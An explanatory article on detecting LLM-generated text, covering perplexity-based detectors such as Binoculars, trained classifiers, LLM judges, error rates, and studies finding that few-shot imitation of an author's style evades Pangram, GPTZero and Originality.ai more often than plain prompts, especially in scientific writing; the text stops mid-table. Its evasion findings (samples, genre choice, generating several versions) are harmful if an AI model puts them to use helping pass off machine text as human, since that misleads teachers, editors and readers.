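# Detecting LLM-generated text from zero-shot and few-shot prompts

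## How detectors judge a text and how a generator is prompted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. AI-text detection tries to tell, from a finished text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Teachers run detectors on essays, editors on submissions, and platforms on reviews and comments. Many tests of these detectors use texts generated from a short, plain instruction. Users can also paste in samples of human writing first, and the model will pick up some of the samples' length, tone and habits. How much this helps a text get past a detector depends on the model, the kind of text, and how the detector works.

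### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The model that writes the text is the generator, and the input that a user gives it is the prompt. In zero-shot generation the prompt holds an instruction and no sample texts. An invented example:

> Write a customer review of a steel electric kettle, about 60 words long. Rating: four stars out of five.

In few-shot generation the same instruction comes after a few samples, which researchers call exemplars:

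> Here are three customer reviews.
>
> "Toaster. Does one side darker than the other but so did the last one. Wife likes the colour."
>
> "Bought this fan for the box room in July, used it four nights, it now lives in the loft. No complaints."
>
> "Third iron in two years. This one leaks less."
>
> Write a customer review of a steel electric kettle, about 60 words long. Rating: four stars out of five.

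The model is the same in zero-shot and few-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt adds exemplars before the model's output, and these change the probabilities of what follows. After three terse reviews, for example, a terse fourth becomes more likely. Few-shot prompting is called style imitation when the exemplars all come from one author and the prompt tells the model to write like that author.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, collected product reviews, among other texts, from seven models. Their zero-shot prompt gave the item, a title, a star rating and a length. Their few-shot prompt placed three human reviews in the chat history, as if the model had already written them in reply to three product names, and then gave only the name of the new product. The two prompts therefore differ not only in the examples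 but also in the title, rating and length, which the few-shot prompt left out. For one television antenna, the human customer had written about giving up satellite TV and about a husband holding the antenna in the air to test it. Given the zero-shot prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote about fifty words of praise ending in "Highly recommend!" Given the few-shot prompt, it wrote about four times as much and closed with a list of pros and cons, so in this case at least, the examples did not make the review sound like a customer's.

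Some detectors are also called "zero-shot", for reasons unrelated to the generator's prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call their detector zero-shot because it needs no training examples from the generator. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) use "zero-shot" and "few-shot" to describe the prompt for a language model that acts as the detector. A "zero-shot detector" can therefore be run on text generated from a few-shot prompt. Calling methods like Binoculars "statistical detectors" avoids the confusion.

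Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions, while prompting leaves them unchanged. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, solely to continue whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained model, and there is evidence that detectors respond largely to the style that post-training produces. Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its post-trained version, are both discussed below. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on chosen texts, such as one novelist's books. It affects everything the model writes afterwards, while exemplars affect only the conversation that contains them.

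### Statistical detectors

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, to every token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) A statistical detector runs the finished text through a language model and records how probable each of its words was. The logarithm of that probability is the word's log-probability. It is zero for a word that was certain and falls further below zero the less likely the word was. Averaging over the text and flipping the sign gives the log-perplexity:

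log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Here L is the number of words and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities, each given the words before it. Perplexity is e raised to this number. Take a five-word sentence with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| kettle | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| boils | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| water | 0.5 | −0.69 |
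| quickly | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The log-probabilities add up to −6.21, so the log-perplexity is 1.24 and the perplexity about 3.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three or four equally likely words. Replacing the last of the five words with "grudgingly", which has a probability of 0.0002, raises the log-perplexity to 2.62 and the perplexity to about 14.

Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because generators favour probable words. That holds when perplexity is measured with the generating model itself. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders have to use a stand-in model, which weakens the signal, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan,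 Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that statistical detectors are highly sensitive to the choice of stand-in.

Another weakness is that perplexity rises with unusual subject matter, whether a person or a model wrote the text, and the detector has no access to the prompt that led to that subject matter. Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, corrects for this with a three-step calculation that compares two closely related models.

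1. Falcon-7B-Instruct scores the actual words of the text, which gives the log-perplexity as above.
2. At each position, Falcon-7B supplies its own probabilities for every possible next word. The method takes the negative log-probability of each such word under Falcon-7B-Instruct and averages these numbers, weighted by Falcon-7B's probabilities. The mean over all positions is the log cross-perplexity. It estimates how improbable the words would have looked if a machine had chosen them at the same points in the text.
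3. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity.

Suppose that after "The kettle is" only three words were possible: "hot", "old" and "haunted". Falcon-7B gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The negative log-probabilities under Falcon-7B-Instruct are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and their weighted average is 0.97. If the text has "hot", the ratio at this position is 0.51 / 0.97, or 0.53. If it has "haunted", the ratio is about 2.4. (The real score averages top and bottom over the whole text before dividing.)

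Hans and colleagues set the Binoculars threshold at 0.901 and label anything below it as machine text. Human texts average around 1. The researchers tried the method on a GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so perplexity alone would have suggested a human author. But its cross-perplexity was also high, and the score was 0.73. The method can also mislabel human text. The US Constitution scores 0.76 because it appears so often in language models' training data that its wording is highly predictable to them. Three of the eleven famous texts that the researchers tested scored below the threshold. Binoculars in effect measures whether a similar model could easily have produced the text, and a model can easily produce a much-quoted document.

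### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from labelled examples. Baidya and colleagues took 23,363 questions that both a person and ChatGPT had answered and labelled each answer "human" or "LLM". They then trained several small language models to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that an LLM wrote a given text. Training adjusts a model's weights so that its estimate rises for LLM answers and falls for human ones. The user then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and classifies any text that scores at or above it as LLM-written.

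Such a classifier will use any difference that separates the two sets of texts, even an accidental one. ChatGPT's answers were longer than people's, and a classifier could have scored well by learning length alone, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. Other accidental differences are harder to find and remove. The detectors were nearly perfect on held-out answers from the same collection, but all of them did worse on a second collection with a different generator and a different type of question.

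Xia and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained a separate detector for each combination of prompt, generator and genre. Most were almost always right on the kind of text they were trained on, but detectors trained on abstracts of scientific papers fell to as low as 57% accuracy on news articles, where guessing would give 50%. To find out why, they compared 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use. For changes of genre, no single feature remained significant after a strict statistical correction. Most likely, many small differences shift at once, so the boundary a detector learned from the old texts no longer fits the new ones.

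Training a detector on more varied data leaves fewer texts unfamiliar to it, though the data cannot cover every way of prompting every model. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that many commercial detectors train on the output of many generators. Pangram, a commercial trained detector that appears repeatedly in the experiments, is among the strongest.

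### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a user asks whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The question and the answer format vary. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable such verdicts are, tells the model that it is an expert at distinguishing AI text from human text and asks for either one of two labels or a rating on a five-point scale from "Definitely Human-Written" to "Definitely AI-Generated".

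*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate prompt. The judge first lists the telling features of the text, each with a quotation, a direction (human or AI) and a strength. It then weighs them and estimates what share of the prose AI wrote, from 0 to 1. A text counts as AI if the share is 0.5 or more. Asking for the observations before the verdict raised accuracy. The judge must also say separately who had the ideas, which most detectors do not assess.

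How well a prompted model detects AI-written text depends mostly on how recent the model is. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On their full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. Older findings that prompting lags far behind trained detectors, including the results of Baidya and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, therefore apply to older models. Accuracy still varies widely between models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), the best model averaged 99.2% and Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 48.5%.

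### Thresholds and error rates

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels as AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. Researchers often report the true-positive rate, or recall, which is 100% minus the false-negative rate. A stricter threshold for labeling a text as AI reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

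A false accusation usually does more harm than a miss, so serious tests set a low false-positive rate, commonly 1% or 0.01%, and measure how many AI texts the detector still catches. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays. The false-positive rate also depends on who wrote the text. Hans and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

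To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It is a convenient number, and it can hide a great deal. Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 AI texts as follows:

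| Score | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 98 | 0 |

Pairing each of the 100 AI texts with each of the 100 human texts gives 10,000 pairs. The 30 top-scoring AI texts score higher than all 100 human texts, and the other 70 score higher than 98 of them. The AI text therefore scores higher in 9,860 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.986. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches every AI text and wrongly flags two human texts. Those two texts both score 0.95, so a school that tolerates at most one false accusation in a hundred has to set the threshold above 0.95. The detector then catches only 30 of the 100 AI texts.

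Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss most AI texts at a low false-positive rate. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts et al., 2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught under 20% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. In the tests of Hans and colleagues, plain perplexity under LLaMA had an AUROC of 0.99 on student essays. It caught 90% of the AI essays at a 1% false-positive rate, but 42% at 0.01%. The problem, as *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out, is that AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates too high for the detector to be usable.

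The AUROC also has a drawback for LLM judges, because a judge that answers only "AI" or "human" has no threshold to vary. *AGENT-X* (2025), which proposes a detector of this type, warns that the confidence scores these models give are poorly calibrated. The paper's main measure is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, but this depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test.

### What counts as LLM-generated text

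All these rates assume an agreed definition of AI text, but there is none. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare published definitions and find them broad and inconsistent. One covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an automatically polished human essay. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, define a text at the document level as AI-generated if the share of its words that came from an AI reaches a stated threshold. They found that this threshold was in effect zero in two well-known datasets, where every document was labelled as AI even though some contained no AI words.

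The texts considered here were written entirely by a model, which makes them the clearest case of LLM-generated text. They include few-shot texts, because the human samples stay in the prompt and the model composes the new document. Human drafts that a model has rewritten are a different problem, and including them would obscure any effect of the prompt. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found that at a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars detected 93.5% of texts that models had written directly and 15.1% of human texts that models had rewritten.

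Even for wholly machine-written text, a benchmark covers only what its prompts elicited. Geng and Poibeau argue that detection usually targets only a subset of what models can write, the text produced by the most common and direct prompts. In a small demonstration on rewriting, they asked GPT-3.5 to polish the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT put the probability that the result was machine-written at 27%. When they added "please" to the prompt, the probability was 79%. A model's output varies from run to run, so one pair of results cannot show that "please" caused the difference, but it does show how much a score can change while the task stays the same.

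Xia and colleagues used six prompting methods, more than most studies. With seven generators and four genres, this produced 504,000 AI texts, a sixth of them from the zero-shot prompt. The six methods still leave out much of what users can do. For example, none was designed to show the model several texts by a single author.

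## Epoch AI's test of plain prompts against five samples of an author's writing

In July 2026, Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, published a study in which three recent models were given five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The same models also wrote on the same topics from a short instruction without samples. The study is the most direct comparison of zero-shot generation and style imitation on recent models, since earlier imitation tests used older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The detectors missed the imitations far more often than they missed the plain texts, and more than half of each detector's misses were in scientific writing.

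### The passages and the detectors

The test uses 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 authors. A third of the authors are bloggers or newsletter writers, a third write short fiction, and a third are scientists. All the passages date from before 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, chose the authors. It copied the passages word for word from archived web pages and, for the scientists, from files on the preprint server arXiv. It then compared each copy with its source and checked the publication date.

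Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages for every author, in this order:

1. The model read the author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its own choosing.
2. Epoch AI reduced the subject of that piece to a short general prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".
3. The same model wrote a second passage from the short prompt alone.

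The test used 99 authors and three models, which gave 297 imitations and 297 passages from basic prompts. Deriving each basic prompt from the finished imitation was sensible because it keeps the two passages on roughly the same topic, and some detectors are affected by subject matter as well as style.

Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors received only prose. GPT-5.5 tended to write about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch's researcher cut the ends off the longest passages. Those passages then stopped mid-thought, so the researcher also removed the last sentences of the others to keep the comparison fair. Texts in real use normally keep their endings. If the closing lines of model-written text are especially easy to recognize, the detectors might have caught somewhat more of the imitations had they been left whole.

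The test used three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026: Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero 2026-05-11-base and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained detectors. Pangram is a language model fine-tuned to classify text, and it does not use perplexity, according to *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026). Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the predictability of the words varies over the text. That puts it closer to the statistical detectors. Pangram 4 has since replaced the tested version, and the company planned to withdraw Pangram 3 after 30 September 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

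Each detector gave a verdict on the whole passage at its default setting. Epoch AI counted an AI passage as caught only if the verdict was "AI". Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, and Epoch AI counted that as a miss because a model had written the entire passage.

### Misses with and without samples

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic-prompt passages missed | Imitations missed |
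|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (0.7%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

With basic prompts, the detectors made three mistakes in 891 verdicts, all on passages by Claude. With imitations of an author's style, they made 115, or 13%. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* gives the same average, 38 misses per 297 passages. The one-line summary on Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee* page puts the misses at "roughly one in five", which fits Originality.ai but is about double the rate for the other two detectors.

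Originality.ai missed the most imitations and also had the most false positives, so a cautious threshold does not explain its misses. Sixteen of its nineteen false positives were on fiction, where it flagged about one in ten human-written passages.

The zeros in the table don't rule out small error rates. If Pangram missed 1% of plainly prompted text, it would still catch all 297 passages about one time in twenty. A false positive rate of 0.6% would likewise produce no errors on the 495 human passages about one time in twenty, if the passages were independent. Epoch AI points out that they are not quite independent, because each author supplied five. If a detector always treated an author's five passages alike, the test would amount to 99 independent trials, and the corresponding rate would be 3%. The test is therefore good evidence that false positives are uncommon with Pangram and GPTZero,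 but it is too small to confirm a rate such as one in ten thousand.

### Scientific writing and the choice of generator

The average over all imitations hides most of the interesting results. In the table below, each cell for a single generator is out of 33 passages, and each total is out of 99.

| Detector | Genre | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
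| Pangram | Fiction | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Pangram | Blogs | 1 (3%) | 0 (0%) | 3 (9%) | 4 (4%) |
| Pangram | Scientific | 4 (12%) | 5 (15%) | 16 (48%) | 25 (25%) |
| GPTZero | Fiction | 1 (3%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPTZero | Blogs | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) | 1 (3%) | 6 (6%) |
| GPTZero | Scientific | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) | 12 (36%) | 24 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | Fiction | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) | 0 (0%) | 5 (5%) |
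| Originality.ai | Blogs | 3 (9%) | 11 (33%) | 5 (15%) | 19 (19%) |
| Originality.ai | Scientific | 7 (21%) | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) | 29 (29%) |

Scientific passages were a third of the imitations but accounted for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses and 24 of GPTZero's 32. Without them, Pangram missed 2.5% of imitations, GPTZero 4% and Originality.ai 12%. The overall miss rates therefore depend on the even split between genres. Pangram's was 10%, but it would be far lower for a magazine that publishes only short stories and far higher for a scientific journal.

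Pangram caught all 99 of the scientific passages that came from basic prompts. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of the model, reports a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 pieces of AI-written academic text. Scientific prose becomes harder to detect when a model writes it after reading samples of a scientist's own writing. Epoch AI did not test why. Perhaps the conventions of a scientific paper leave less room for a model's own habits, so a few samples are enough to correct those that remain. In a story, the model still has to invent people, events and images, and its usual choices may show through a borrowed style. Equations are a less likely cause, since Masrour, Spero and colleagues warn that dense equations make Pangram more likely to flag human text, not to miss AI text.

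Pangram's training may partly explain the gap between the two prompts. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), the company has a language model write a new text on the same topic as each human text. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026) adds that the AI texts match the originals in length and tone. A passage from one of the basic prompts is probably close to the detector's training data, while a passage from a model given 2,500 words of one author's writing may be less similar. However, this would apply equally to novelists and scientists, yet Pangram missed only one imitation of a fiction writer.

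Which generator is hardest to detect depends on the detector. Over all genres, Pangram missed 20 of Gemini's 99 imitations and 5 each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. Originality.ai missed 27 of GPT-5.5's, 14 of Gemini's and 12 of Claude's. The two detectors differed most on blogs, where Originality.ai missed a third of GPT-5.5's imitations and Pangram missed none. GPTZero missed 14 of Gemini's, 10 of GPT-5.5's and 8 of Claude's, differences small enough to be due to chance.

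Some evidence suggests that Pangram handles different companies' models differently. Masrour and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that Pangram computes internally for each text, to predict which of six model families had written it. The classifier was right up to 91% of the time, although Pangram's training had not included labels for which model wrote each text. If these numbers set Gemini's prose apart from other models' prose, Pangram could also be worse at detecting it. The release notes for version 3.3 mention better detection of recent Claude and GPT models but not Gemini, which may have contributed to any weakness on Gemini.

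Two results suggest that the update was not the only cause. Pangram caught all 99 passages that Gemini wrote from plain prompts, so it evidently recognised the model's ordinary style. GPTZero, which works differently, also missed more scientific passages by Gemini than by either of the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be good at imitating scientists, at least in the features that these two detectors depend on. Originality.ai's results fit this explanation less well, since it missed more of GPT-5.5's scientific passages than of Gemini's.

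### How much a cell of 33 passages can show

Pangram's 48% on Gemini's scientific imitations is the most striking number in the study, and it rests on 33 passages. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of passages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 16 misses in 33 passages, p is 0.485.

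- The midpoint is (0.485 + 0.058) / 1.116, or 0.486.
- The distance from the midpoint to either end is 0.180 / 1.116, or 0.161.
- The interval therefore runs from 0.325 to 0.648, roughly 32% to 65%.

So Pangram might miss anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds of such passages. The 48% figure is also the highest of the 27 cells in the table. Chance tends to inflate the highest of many noisy results, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a somewhat lower rate.

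For Pangram, the difference between generators is more certain than the exact figure. Pangram missed five of GPT-5.5's 33 scientific imitations, and the interval for that rate, 7% to 31%, lies entirely below Gemini's. GPTZero's intervals, 22% to 53% for Gemini and 11% to 38% for GPT-5.5, overlap considerably, so the order of the two generators could easily reverse in a second test.

The genre comparison uses larger groups, with 99 passages per genre for each detector. Pangram's 25% miss rate on scientific writing has an interval of about 18% to 35%, far above its 1% on fiction and 4% on blogs. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, but they were tested on the same passages, so this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. If Gemini happened to produce some unusually good imitations, all three could have missed the same ones.

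Pangram missed 25 of the 99 scientific imitations and GPTZero missed 24, but these totals don't show how many passages both detectors missed. An editor who treats a passage as AI if either detector flags it could miss none of the imitations, if the two sets of misses don't overlap, or as many as 24, if Pangram also missed everything GPTZero did. In the latter case, adding GPTZero to Pangram would catch only one more passage.

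### What a clean verdict is worth

An editor looking at a cleared passage needs to know the chance that this particular passage is AI, and that depends on how much AI text arrived in the first place as well as on the miss rate. Suppose that a journal checks 1,000 scientific passages with Pangram. Of these, 200 are AI imitations and 800 are human. With the 25% miss rate and no false positives, the results are:

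| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI imitations | 150 | 50 |
| Human passages | 0 | 800 |

Of the 850 passages Pangram clears, 50 (5.9%) are AI-written. A randomly chosen passage had a 20% chance of being AI-written before the check, so a clean verdict is informative even though Pangram misses a quarter of the imitations. If half of the 1,000 passages were imitations, Pangram would clear 125 of them and 500 human passages, so 20% of the cleared passages would be AI-written.

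The result is very different if few people supply samples. Suppose that 180 of the 200 AI passages came from basic prompts and only 20 were imitations. At the rates in the study, Pangram would miss none of the 180 and about five of the 20, so fewer than 1% of the passages it cleared would be AI. Epoch AI did not measure how often people try imitation, so a journal cannot use the study's miss rates alone to estimate how much AI text it is accepting.

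The assumption of no false positives affects how reliable the flags are. Pangram flagged none of the study's 165 human scientific passages, but a true false positive rate of up to about 1.8% would be compatible with that result, even if the passages were fully independent. At 1.8%, the journal would wrongly flag about 14 human passages alongside the 150 imitations, and roughly one accusation in eleven would be false.

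### "Mixed" verdicts

Pangram and GPTZero gave a "Mixed" verdict to some of the imitations counted as misses. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate falls from 10.1% to 6.1% (from 30 passages to 18), and GPTZero's falls from 10.8% to 8.8% (from 32 to 26). Originality.ai has no such verdict, so it still has 53 misses, and the gap between it and the other two widens.

Pangram arrives at "Mixed" by dividing a text into segments and labelling each one. Its technical documentation, *AI Detection*, gives an example of a text with seven AI-generated segments, two AI-assisted and one human, which is rated "Mixed" overall. By rating twelve of the imitations "Mixed", Pangram gave a warning but misjudged how much of each passage a model had written.

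Whether these passages count as missed depends on how the user treats the verdicts. A platform that automatically removes only texts labeled "AI" would let all 30 through. A teacher who checks every text not labeled "Human" would have checked at least twelve of them. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero returned "Mixed" for any of the 495 human passages, so in this test the teacher's rule catches more AI text without adding false positives. It would not remove the genre effect, because even if all twelve of Pangram's "Mixed" imitations were scientific, 13 of the 99 scientific imitations would remain undetected.

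Pangram also has an "AI-Assisted" verdict. According to Masrour and colleagues, scores of 0.75 and above mean AI, scores up to 0.25 mean human, and scores in between mean lighter or heavier assistance. Epoch AI's recount reclassifies only the "Mixed" passages, so any imitation that Pangram called "AI-Assisted" would still be among the 18 misses. An update three days before version 3.3.2 also changed how Pangram divides texts of more than 450 words, a length that a typical passage in the study only just exceeds.

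### What the imitation prompt changed

The imitation prompt differed from the plain prompt in three ways: it included the five samples, told the model to copy the author's style, and let it choose its own subject. Any of these could have made the text harder to detect, and the study has no condition that separates them, so the difference between 0% and 10% can't be attributed to the samples alone.

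The instruction to imitate may have some effect even without the samples. The authors in the study are well known and published a good deal before 2022, so the models may have been trained on their work. Asking for a piece in the style of a named author, without samples, would show how much the samples add to what a model learned in training. Another test could provide the samples without the instruction. For an unknown writer, a model would have to rely almost entirely on the samples, and its imitations might be less convincing.

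A subtler problem is that Epoch AI matched the topics only in general terms. A model that has just read five stories by one writer might choose a subject as specific as a particular dog going missing from a particular boatyard. The basic prompt would mention only the lost dog, and the model would fill in the rest with its default names and plots. Those defaults could account for some of what the detectors picked up in the plain passages. To rule this out, both prompts would have to specify the same subject in the same detail.

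In an informal trial, Ronacher gave Claude Opus 5 a plan for an eight-paragraph post, with background material and a length limit, and thought the result still read as entirely AI-generated. This is one reader's impression of one text, but it suggests that detailed information about content cannot replace samples of style.

The study is a good comparison of two ways of using a model, because people who paste in their own writing will usually also ask the model to match it. The free choice of subject is less realistic, since students and employees mostly write on subjects that someone else has set. The miss rate for imitations on a set subject could be higher or lower than the study's.

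All the passages were about 500 words long, and length affects Pangram's results. Aerts explains that more words let Pangram place a text more precisely among the human and AI texts it was trained on. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labeled a section of about 300 words from an old essay, which he wrote without AI, as 100% AI. It then labeled the full essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that a rate measured at 500 words may not hold for a product review or a dissertation chapter.

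Every imitation was based on five passages, so the study cannot show whether one would have been enough or whether twenty would have fooled the detectors more often. It also did not test what happens when a user edits the result, runs it through a paraphrasing tool or asks for several versions. Asking for several versions could make evasion much more likely. If each scientific imitation had an independent 25% chance of getting past Pangram, a user who generated three and checked them all would have a 58% chance of finding at least one that passed. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that copies an author's style badly once is likely to do so again.

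## GPT-4o, Gemini and other models imitating individual authors

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to write like office workers, journalists, bloggers and forum users. The experiment was earlier and much larger than Epoch AI's, and it set the subjects and varied the number of samples. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the detection rates may not hold for current ones. The study is still useful because it measured how closely a text resembled its supposed author's writing separately from whether a detector classified it as human, and a text could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

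### Four hundred authors and a fixed subject

| Collection | Genre | Authors | Texts to imitate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT50 | News articles | 50 | 2,500 | 584 |
| Enron | Work emails | 150 | 3,884 | 309 |
| Reddit | Forum posts | 100 | 8,451 | 333 |
| Blog | Personal blogs | 100 | 25,224 | 319 |

GPT-4.1 summarised each of these 40,059 texts, and the generator wrote a new text from each summary. The zero-shot prompt contained only the summary, the genre and a word count. The few-shot prompt added five other randomly chosen texts by the same author and told the generator to make its writing indistinguishable from that author's work. Both prompts contained the same summary, so the subject was better controlled than in Epoch AI's test, but the few-shot prompt still introduced the samples and the instruction to imitate together.

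GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, generated text from both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick received only the few-shot prompt. All six ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. Chatbots normally allow some randomness, so these texts may have been more predictable, and easier to detect, than the text ordinary users get.

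### Attribution and verification

Authorship attribution means choosing the writer of a text from a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on half of each author's texts and had them rank all the candidates for each imitation. An imitation counted as successful if the classifier ranked the imitated author in the top five. Guessing would achieve this 10% of the time with 50 journalists and about 3% of the time with 150 Enron employees. For unseen texts that the authors wrote themselves, the classifiers ranked the right person in the top five 80% to 96% of the time.

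Authorship verification takes two texts and asks whether the same person wrote both. Here the researchers paired each imitation with the human text behind its summary. On pairs of human texts, their verification classifiers were right 88% to 91% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on both measures were typical:

| Genre | Attribution, zero-shot | Attribution, few-shot | Verification, zero-shot | Verification, few-shot |
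|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 10% | 21% |

Writing samples improved the imitations in every genre. The few-shot texts were also closer to the author's style than the zero-shot ones on a separate statistical profile of each author's vocabulary and syntax.

The zero-shot results help separate imitation of style from other influences on the score. When Gemini was given no samples of a journalist's work, attribution classifiers still placed the right journalist in their top five for 88% of its texts. Wang and colleagues put this down to subject matter, since each journalist tends to cover particular topics. Verification has the same weakness, because an imitation and its original share a summary. Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate news and email fairly well and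 struggle with blogs and forums, but most of the apparent success on news was already present in the zero-shot results. The gain from adding samples is a better measure of imitation. For attribution, that gain was 31 points on email, 25 on blogs and only 4 on news.

GPT-4o's imitations did worse against stricter verification methods. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, point out that the everyday-author study relied on a custom verifier. They ran six established methods on GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets, and the methods mostly rejected them. Elaborate prompts did no better than a one-sentence request. The task differed somewhat from the earlier study's, since GPT-4o had to rewrite another person's text in the target author's style. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Gupta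 and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found that 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations of product reviews passed as the author's, largely because the model copied sentences from the samples. No other model exceeded 2.5%.

### What GPTZero labelled human

Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through GPTZero, which labelled at least 99.2% of the human originals in each collection as human. The table shows the percentage of AI texts that GPTZero labelled human, which is in effect its false-negative rate.

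| Generator | Prompt | News | Email | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 0.1 | 16.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zero-shot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Few-shot | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zero-shot | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Few-shot | 20.5 | 54.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 |
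| Gemma 3 27B | Zero-shot | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
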